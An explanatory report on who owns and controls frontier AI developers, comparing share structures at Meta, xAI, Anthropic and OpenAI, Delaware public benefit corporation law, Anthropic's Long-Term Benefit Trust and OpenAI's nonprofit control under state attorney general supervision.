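# The independence and oversight of frontier AI developers

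## Who builds frontier AI, and what independence means

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are only a handful. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company SpaceX now owns. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot and the online retailer Alibaba.

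Arguments about these companies usually concern their independence or their oversight. Independence here means the ability to make decisions that no other party can dictate or veto. Oversight means the power of someone outside management to get information, demand changes, or delay or stop an action. The two are in tension because a company that nobody can overrule is fully independent but has no effective oversight.

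Several developers say they exist for more than profit. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, the law professor Lévesque (2026) compares the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that all three promise to benefit humanity, although the companies have quite different legal forms. Lévesque thinks the forms make little difference in the end, because AI needs so much capital that every company resolves conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. That may be right, but judging it requires knowing who can compel these companies to act, which depends on their boards and shares.

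### Boards, shares and votes

Shareholders own a company but don't run it. They elect a board of directors, and the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and supervises the managers who make the rest. So whoever can choose most of the directors can eventually get the chief executive they want.

Each director has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the organisation and those it serves, and so is not simply a delegate of the people who elected them. Loyalty rules out using the post for private gain, and care means getting the facts before deciding. In an ordinary company "those it serves" are the shareholders, and American courts mostly leave directors alone if they were honest, informed and had no personal stake in the outcome. A director can therefore hold back a risky model, provided there is some explanation of how this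 serves the company in the long run. But the director can't safely say that shareholders should lose money permanently to benefit people outside the company.

By default each share carries one vote, so voting power is proportional to ownership. Founders who want to sell ownership but keep control create classes of shares with different numbers of votes. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports, for example, that Meta's Class A shares carry one vote and its Class B shares ten, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, owns about 13.4% of the company, mostly in Class B. Suppose all his shares were Class B and everyone else's were Class A. Out of every 100 shares, his 13.4 would carry 134 votes and the other 86.6 would carry 86.6, giving him 134 of 220.6 votes, or about 61%. His actual share of the votes is 60.6%, which lets him elect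 every director alone.

On the same assumption, Zuckerberg would keep his voting majority until his stake fell to one-eleventh, about 9.1%. Issuing new Class A shares reduces his stake, and Meta wants outside capital. It forecast capital spending of $135 billion to $140 billion for 2026, and its free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter. In October 2026 it announced a new Class C share with no votes, which it can sell to investors or give to staff without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power. His majority was not in much danger, as Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost it, Gerut reports from a company filing. But Zuckerberg also wanted to be able to fund a philanthropic pledge and pay a possible California wealth tax, and the new shares let him sell some stock without losing votes.

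Musk has even tighter control of xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public, dates the purchase of xAI to 2 February 2026 and describes it as a deal between companies under common control, so Musk controlled xAI both before and after the sale. The Next Web (2026) valued xAI at about $250 billion of the combined company's $1.25 trillion, so SpaceX shareholders mostly own rockets and satellites. When SpaceX filed in May 2026, Musk held 12.3% of its one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of its ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Under the terms in SpaceX's filing, Class B holders alone also elect a majority of the board, so Musk would keep control of the board even if his share of the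 combined vote fell below half.

OpenAI and Anthropic also separate voting power from equity, but they give much of that power to bodies with a mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure* page, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the business's directors and can replace them at any time, although in October 2025 it held only 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft. Those percentages predate the 2026 investments, after which the Japanese group SoftBank held about 13%, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

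Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share. One lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the directors. Another class, a single share held by the seven co-founders' joint company, carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining board seats. Neither class entitles its holder to any of the company's money. Amazon and Google, by contrast, have large financial stakes but generally no votes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes Anthropic expected them to hold after its flotation in November 2026.

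Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Alphabet shares that carry ten votes each.

The Chinese developers have less in common with one another. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. As of early 2025, Liang owned a large majority of DeepSeek, and its funding had come from High-Flyer instead of venture capital. Alibaba trades in New York and Hong Kong, and its shares carry equal votes, but a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership has the exclusive right to nominate a majority of the board. Shareholders can reject a nominee, but then the partnership picks someone else. Moonshot is a start-up that Yang Zhilin co-founded in 2023 with venture money. Its biggest known backer is Alibaba, a direct competitor, which reported a stake of about 36% in March 2024. Moonshot has raised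 more money since, so that stake has probably changed.

| Developer | Who owns it | Who controls it | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47%; SoftBank later reached about 13% | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director | October 2025, OpenAI; SoftBank, November 2026, Sina |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%; founders, staff and other investors hold the rest | The Trust elects most directors; the founders have 50.1% of most other votes | October 2026, Anthropic; stakes as projected in November 2026, EconoTimes |
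| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, which has public shareholders | Page and Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Early 2025 |
| Meta | Public shareholders; Zuckerberg 13.4% | Zuckerberg, with 60.6% of votes | October 2026, Gerut |
| xAI | SpaceX | Musk, with 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its flotation | May 2026, investingLive |
| DeepSeek | Liang, with a large majority | Liang | Early 2025 |
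| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Alibaba Partnership, which nominates most directors | Rule in place since the 2014 flotation |
| Moonshot | Founders and venture investors; Alibaba about 36% | Private company under Yang's leadership | Stake as of March 2024 |

Outside investors cannot elect a majority of the board at any of the five American developers. They may well have a lot of power over these companies, but any such power would come from something other than votes.

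### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters must name a public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in the charter.

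The requirement to balance the three interests is weak, because the law sets no weights and puts none of them first. OpenAI says that its new form requires it to advance its mission, which is stronger than anything in the statute. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public purpose. A director who strikes the balance meets the fiduciary duty to shareholders and the company if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few decisions fail that test. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, which matters at firms that pay people in shares. A failure to balance also does not normally amount to bad faith or disloyalty, for which a company can't shield its directors from paying damages.

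A board may have to decide whether to release a profitable model that its own staff consider dangerous. If the directors hold it back, they have a good legal defence against angry investors. If they release it after reading the reports and discussing it, they have nearly as good a defence against anyone who thinks they betrayed the mission. The legal form therefore permits a board to put safety ahead of profit but does very little to make it do so.

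Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary company face no such minimum, according to the law textbook Open Casebook, so the public benefit form makes directors harder to challenge in this respect.

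The threshold varies widely in practice. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that 2% was worth about $10 billion. Anthropic now trades on Nasdaq, so a $2 million stake is enough to secure the right. At the $74 midpoint of its offering range, that would have been about 27,000 shares. OpenAI's threshold would fall in the same way if it listed, and it filed confidential paperwork for a flotation in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

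A member of the public without the required shares can't sue under this rule. Someone injured by a model can still sue over the injury under other laws, but not over the company's neglect of its stated purpose. Directors must give shareholders a statement on the public benefit at least every two years, but they have to publish it only if the company's charter or bylaws require it.

### Independent of whom?

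A description of an AI developer as "independent" is incomplete unless it says from whom. The word can refer to at least four different relationships, and a company can be much more independent in one than in another.

Share classes are designed to protect a company's independence from investors, and the American developers have that independence if it is measured by votes. Lévesque objects that votes are the wrong measure, because a company that must keep raising money has to keep pleasing investors. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures Lévesque takes from its filings. Even Meta, where no investor can outvote Zuckerberg, redesigned its shares partly because it needed outside capital. Dependence on suppliers of computing power raises the same worry, and some of those suppliers are also investors.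 Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and sell it cloud services.

Google is also Anthropic's rival, which makes independence from rivals a separate problem. In its filing, as quoted by EconoTimes, Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). These ties don't let one developer vote down another's plans, but they could let it make those plans much harder to carry out.

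Developers are also subject to governments. OpenAI needed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could complete its 2025 restructuring. Chinese developers work under a 2017 law that requires organisations to support state intelligence work. People who otherwise agree about AI oversight can disagree about whether developers should be independent of governments. People who want binding regulation want developers to have less independence, while those who fear what a state would do with advanced AI want them to have more.

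The last relationship is between the overseers and the people they oversee. An overseer who depends on management for a job, a fortune or all relevant information is a weak check. Zuckerberg can remove Meta's directors. A committee of them still showed some independence by negotiating over the new shares for months, sometimes contentiously, and at one point discussing resignation. The final terms let Zuckerberg sell only a fifth of the new shares freely; each further sale requires him to give up a voting share as well. But the directors' best threat was to leave, and Zuckerberg could have chosen their replacements.

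The mission-led companies have milder versions of the problem. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, as Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, noted in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). At OpenAI, most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business. The nonprofit's wealth depends on the business. Its interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

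Founder control shows why these kinds of independence should be considered separately. Zuckerberg's votes make Meta about as independent of its investors as a listed company can be, but they also leave its board with little independence from him.

### What an overseer can do

Overseers also differ in what they can do, and it helps to rank their powers from weakest to strongest.

The weakest power is access to information, which means being able to see test results, read internal documents or question staff. Every other power depends on it, but outsiders have little of it. Aprill complains that companies don't have to publish much, so it is hard to tell how well anyone governs them.

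Next comes the power to advise. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, after which the chief executive, or someone standing in, decides. (The group is part of the company's own staff, so it isn't oversight in the sense used here, but outside advisers have the same weakness. Management can thank them and carry on.)

A body with the power to delay can hold up an action without deciding whether it should happen. America's securities regulator has roughly this power over public share offerings. Anthropic could not sell its shares until its registration took effect, but the front page of the filing states that the regulator has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. Delay matters more than it may seem to in a fast-moving industry, where a company can lose its lead in a few months.

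The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can veto new models, even those that meet the company's own safety thresholds.

The strongest power is the power to dismiss directors. The OpenAI Foundation has it over every director of the business, and Anthropic's Trust has it over the directors it elects. It is also the clumsiest power, since nobody can dismiss a board over each product launch. A body that holds it doesn't necessarily hold the weaker powers. Frazier found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that the decision to release a dangerous model must go to the board, let alone to the Trust.

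Legal power can also prove ineffective when it is used. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Staff revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

### The main answers

People who think frontier developers need more oversight disagree about who should provide it. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its board. OpenAI relies on a nonprofit that controls the business and answers to state attorneys general for how it does so. Others want independent evaluators to work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees, because evaluators can't check what they can't see. Supporters of binding law argue that only a state can force an unwilling company to stop. Defenders of voluntary pledges reply that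 developers understand the technology best and can revise their own rules faster than a legislature can change the law. Advocates of joint development want several companies or states to build advanced AI in one project under shared control, so that no developer has to cut corners to keep up with a rival.

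## The case for a trust that appoints the board: Anthropic

Anthropic has planned since about the time it was founded to let outsiders with no financial stake elect most of its directors. It wrote an early version of the plan into its investment documents in 2021, reworked it with outside lawyers, and set up the current Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023.

### Why outsiders should choose the directors

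Anthropic based its 2023 case for the trust on directors' accountability to shareholders. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and many companies also pay directors partly in shares. Directors therefore have strong reasons to put shareholders' financial interests first, whatever they privately think about the public good.

Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent by bargaining with the company over terms. The general public has no contract with the company and can't charge it for the damage it does. Economists call such harms to third parties externalities, and pollution is the usual example. Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities are, the less an ordinary board will serve the public. It thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before, including "fundamental threats to humanity", and that the law had not yet adapted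 to them.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but it conceded that this wasn't enough, because the legal form doesn't make directors answer to anyone who cares about the public interest. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which elects directors but gets no share of the company's profits. Directors who want to keep their seats then have a reason to take the mission seriously.

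Anthropic's founders could have avoided shareholder pressure by not taking investors' money. But they thought the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. The three were the company's outside lawyers on the design. Leading in technology and sales takes capital, so the founders wanted a structure that let investors fund the company without controlling it. The Trust doesn't address the objection that a safety-minded company should stay out of the race altogether.

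Anthropic created the Trust with extreme events in mind. The Trust could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by hostile states, before trying to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business, where it thought profit and public benefit mostly went together.

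Taking away a trustee's financial stake removes a bad motive without supplying a good one, so a trustee with nothing to gain or lose could still be inattentive. Morley and colleagues answer that trustees serve one-year terms, so their peers regularly have to decide whether to keep them. This check helps only if the peers are paying attention.

### The structure after the flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering came to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in all, Anthropic (2026) announced. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement, and the company sold the rest. The buyers got very little say. Their Class A shares will not normally let them change the result of any shareholder vote, according to the prospectus, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share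 structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes. The company has five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
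| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise in stages to a majority. It now elects four of seven. Its single Class T share has no expiry date but carries no vote on other shareholder decisions.

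Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND; Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control; Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, although they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

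Only Shah, who chairs the Trust, was still a trustee in October 2026. The other three trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of America's central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined and left in between. When he joined, Anthropic described the Trust as having two jobs, selecting directors and advising the company's leaders.

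Anthropic created the founders' Class F share for the flotation, and it elects the three directors whom the Trust doesn't. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a guide to the company's charter as it stood shortly before the flotation, lists two directors elected by ordinary shareholders, one by holders of preferred shares (the kind that venture investors usually buy) and four by the Trust. So the flotation left the Trust with its majority and moved the investors' seat to the founders.

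The founders vote their share as a block if most of them agree. Otherwise, it follows the split among Class A votes, which gives ordinary shareholders more influence. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share of the vote, and a founder can keep a say in it even after giving away 98% of their own shares. The founders lose this share once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. They can also choose to give up control ten years after Anthropic goes public, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

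The same summary describes a check on the Trust that Anthropic hadn't mentioned in 2023. One of the Trust's four seats is a "designated" seat. When the Trust nominates someone for it, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. The Class E shares presumably exist for such votes. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

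The Trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain major actions, though this doesn't give it a veto. Under the charter that loops describes, these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model and selling a majority of the shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Since the Class T share carries no general vote, the Trust would presumably have to do this through the directors it appoints.

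### Who can change or end the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and tried to prevent investors from abolishing it at will while still allowing changes in case the trustees went wrong. In 2023 there were three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, so that route has closed. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", and the supermajority required was to grow as the Trust became more powerful.

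The failsafe appears to have survived the flotation, though it may apply only after founder control ends. According to 凤凰网's summary of the October prospectus, the Trust continues after that point until either 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it or the Trust itself withdraws with the board's approval. The summary does not make clear whether an 85% vote could also end the Trust while the founders' share still exists.

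If the 85% is a share of all general votes, outside investors cannot reach it without the founders for now, because the founders hold 50.1%. If it counts only ordinary shares, the founders would probably need some allies to block a vote. Blocking takes just over 15%, and they own about a tenth of the company on Lichtenberg's figures, with about 240 million shares each and roughly 1.7 billion in total. They would need more allies later, since each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

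Anthropic has also planned for when the founders' share is gone. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. This is an old defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace all the elected directors at once. KSL reports that if the Class T share ever reached someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Those provisions are weak, so losing the Trust would be serious.

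### How the Trust could block a release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that the founders want to sell and the trustees consider too dangerous.

The trustees first have to find out about it. Their right to notice may not help, because a company can sell access to a model without transferring the model to anyone. But they also have a broad right to request information that bears on the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, and Morley and colleagues give confidential customer information and clearly disproportionate cost as examples. Neither seems to justify withholding safety tests.

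The trustees can then advise against the release, but management can ignore them. The trustees have no vote on it, so their next step is to persuade the four directors they elected. Those directors owe their duties to the company and have to make up their own minds. If all four agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three and order a delay, even though Frazier, in the interview with Stokel-Walker, found no explicit rule that such a decision must come to the board.

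The result changes when one of the Trust's four board seats is empty, as one was from May 2026 until at least late October. With three directors on each side, the pre-flotation charter let the chief executive, co-founder Dario Amodei, break the tie, so the release would go ahead. The rule excluded a chief executive with a conflict of interest, but wanting to sell a product probably doesn't count as one.

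If the Trust's directors side with the founders, the Trust can replace them, but the designated director may then decide the vote. Suppose the Trust installs three new directors who oppose the release, while the designated director supports it. The three directors elected by the founders then have a fourth vote, and the model goes on sale. To block the release, the Trust must also replace the designated director. Unless it can allege misconduct, it needs the approval of a committee that includes Daniela Amodei, or the support of the staff, to remove that director. Appointing the replacement requires the same approval.

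Employees might well back the Trust, since some of them presumably joined Anthropic because of its mission. But many also own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided with the chief executive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer on AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The count of board votes supports this, at least when the designated director agrees with the founders.

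If the staff vote with the Trust, its new majority can stop the release and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. The founders can't prevent this with their 50.1%, because it doesn't let them remove the Trust's directors. They could still lawfully threaten to leave and take colleagues with them, which may be their strongest leverage.

All of this takes time, but Morley and colleagues give no timetable for replacing a director, and 凤凰网 gives none for the employee vote. Neither explains whether management may release the model during the dispute. If the founders can do so, the Trust's power is mostly to punish them afterwards. Morley and colleagues also don't state how many trustees must agree before the Trust acts, although four trustees could easily split evenly.

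### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, predates the flotation. It points out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. It also raises a concern about a clause that lets the company and some large shareholders enforce the trust agreement. That clause is probably harmless, because the Trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its rules, so someone else needs the right to sue.

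The failsafe is a more serious problem. Anthropic defends it by arguing that people rarely get a new institution right the first time, and that shareholders need some protection against trustees who misuse their power. There is also little experience to go on, since Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, finds that only three for-profit companies have ever had mission guardians with power to override investors.

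*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) draws a warning from the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The company had an independent board to guard its social mission, but Unilever owned it, and Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive for supporting its political activism. Anthropic's Trust is in a stronger position than that board was, since the directors it elects can choose the chief executive. If the 85% rule works as 凤凰网 describes it, the stock market listing has also made an investor revolt much less likely, at least while the founders remain.

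That protection comes from the founders, however, and critics can reasonably ask who protects the Trust from them. The founders include the chief executive and the president, the managers the Trust is supposed to watch. Anthropic replies in its prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of a Reuters report. The founders also couldn't have kept much influence through ordinary shares. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

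This is a decent argument for trusting the founders over shareholders who want profits, but a much weaker one for giving the founders influence over the Trust's own seats. The Trust would have kept its majority of the board without the founders' share, and a dispute between the founders and the trustees would be about whether the founders' intentions are good.

Secrecy makes these questions harder to settle. In early October 2026 neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and loops noted that the voting agreement might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Anthropic did publish an outline in 2023, and its prospectus disclosed a good deal more, including the employee vote. But an outline isn't enough when a single clause about one seat can decide who wins a dispute.

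The vacancies are partly the Trust's fault. loops complained that it should already have filled the board seat, which had been open for five months. The Trust did recruit two trustees in that time, and a careful search for a director can take a while (the search for the first trustees took a year). But the Trust's main power is a one-vote majority, so it should move quickly when it loses that vote.

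Others doubt that the trustees are independent, because the company picked the first ones and they picked the rest. Someone had to choose the first trustees, and Morley and colleagues compare the trust to the boards of nonprofit hospitals, which also elect their own successors. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. They are clearly independent financially, but they must consult the chief executive about new trustees, which gives management a chance to influence the choice. A group that picks its own members also tends to pick people it already finds agreeable.

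Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Christiano was a specialist in AI safety, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 had that background. A defender could answer that the trustees' job is to choose directors, and that they can ask for technical advice. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The specialist knowledge would therefore have to come from elsewhere, most likely from Anthropic's staff.

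The last objection concerns the mission. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the prospectus leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Anthropic has promised to publish a yearly assessment, which is more than Delaware law requires, and the first, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), ends with comments from the Trust. But Anthropic chose the five goals that the report uses to measure its progress, and they are very broad, such as AI that "strengthens democracy and global stability".

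A public benefit charter is designed to give directors some leeway. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Under a public benefit charter, directors are supposed to be able to refuse such an offer, but they can also accept it, so a great deal depends on who the directors are and who can replace them.

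Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The flotation may bring that test closer. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects it to put the structure under growing pressure. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts starkly with profit. Frazier's own reading of the prospectus suggests one improvement, a written rule that sends the release of a dangerous model to the board. The Trust's directors would then vote before the release, and the trustees would not have to find out about it for themselves.

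## The case for nonprofit control under state supervision: OpenAI

OpenAI already has something close to the rule Frazier would like Anthropic to adopt. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware in writing that the committee will keep this power. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, whose duties include supervising its charities.

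### Why a charity, and why the state

A charity has no owners. Its directors owe their duties to its purpose and can't pay out its assets as profit. That makes a charity an attractive parent for a company whose investors might otherwise come first. But the people a charity exists to help are usually too scattered to hold its directors to account, so American law lets the state do it for them. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and for OpenAI those are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

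If an ordinary public benefit corporation neglects its public purpose, only its larger shareholders can hold it accountable. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also supervise OpenAI. They have no financial stake in the company, and they are elected, so its managers can't dismiss them.

The state supervises the charity, not the business. It can reach the business only through the nonprofit's power over it, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains. (Not For Private Gain is a group of lawyers and campaigners, originally including a former OpenAI employee, that opposed the restructuring.) If the nonprofit gives up any of that power, the state loses it too.

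### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, with Elon Musk among its founders. According to Fortune (2026), its stated goal in early filings was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money it needed, but capped what investors could earn. If the cap were ten times the investment, for example, someone who put in $10 million could collect up to $100 million, and any further earnings would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly and reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of valuable work.

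In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nearly all of this. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity for causes such as health care, education and science. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control but the profit caps would be removed. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome.

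| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Direct management of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Profits above the caps | Go to the nonprofit | No longer go to the nonprofit | No longer go to the nonprofit |
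| Nonprofit's equity | Reportedly about 2% | Roughly 9% to 19%, from press reports | 26%, plus a warrant for more |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |

The loss of the caps is hard to value because OpenAI has not disclosed their details. It also has not disclosed the full terms of the warrant, which entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would make it worth roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares.

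If OpenAI becomes an ordinary business success, 26% is much better for the nonprofit than 2%. But the caps were meant for an extraordinary success. If AGI brought OpenAI a large part of the world's profits, the old rule would have sent most of them to the nonprofit, while the new one would leave about three-quarters to other shareholders, less whatever the warrant is worth. OpenAI responds that the stake and the warrant together position the nonprofit to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". That may be true, but it is a smaller promise than the original. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when its mission might call for caution.

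### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI's promises to California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which has 28 clauses. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a "Statement of No Objection" with counterparts to nearly all of California's demands, but not to two clauses about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California.

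The first group of clauses concerns control. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it keeps these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, but so can the shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter allows a two-thirds vote of shareholders to remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to ownership, the Foundation's 26% stake is not enough to block such a vote by itself, but holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

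The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself, issue more Class N shares, create other shares that vote on directors, or weaken the Foundation's rights. The Foundation can give up its Class N shares only if its own board decides to.

The company must have the same mission as the Foundation, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. In most decisions, the company's directors can weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, but on "safety and security issues" they must consider only the mission.

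This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, because OpenAI's directors can't defend releasing a dangerous but profitable model by saying they struck a balance. They might still argue that the mission needs the revenue, and a court could find that hard to disprove, but they would at least have to justify the release by the mission.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend the board's meetings and see its papers.

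Other clauses are meant to give the Foundation some independence from the company. Within a year of the deal, the Foundation had to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, and its audit, pay and nominations committees must consist entirely of independent directors. Directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training on their different duties.

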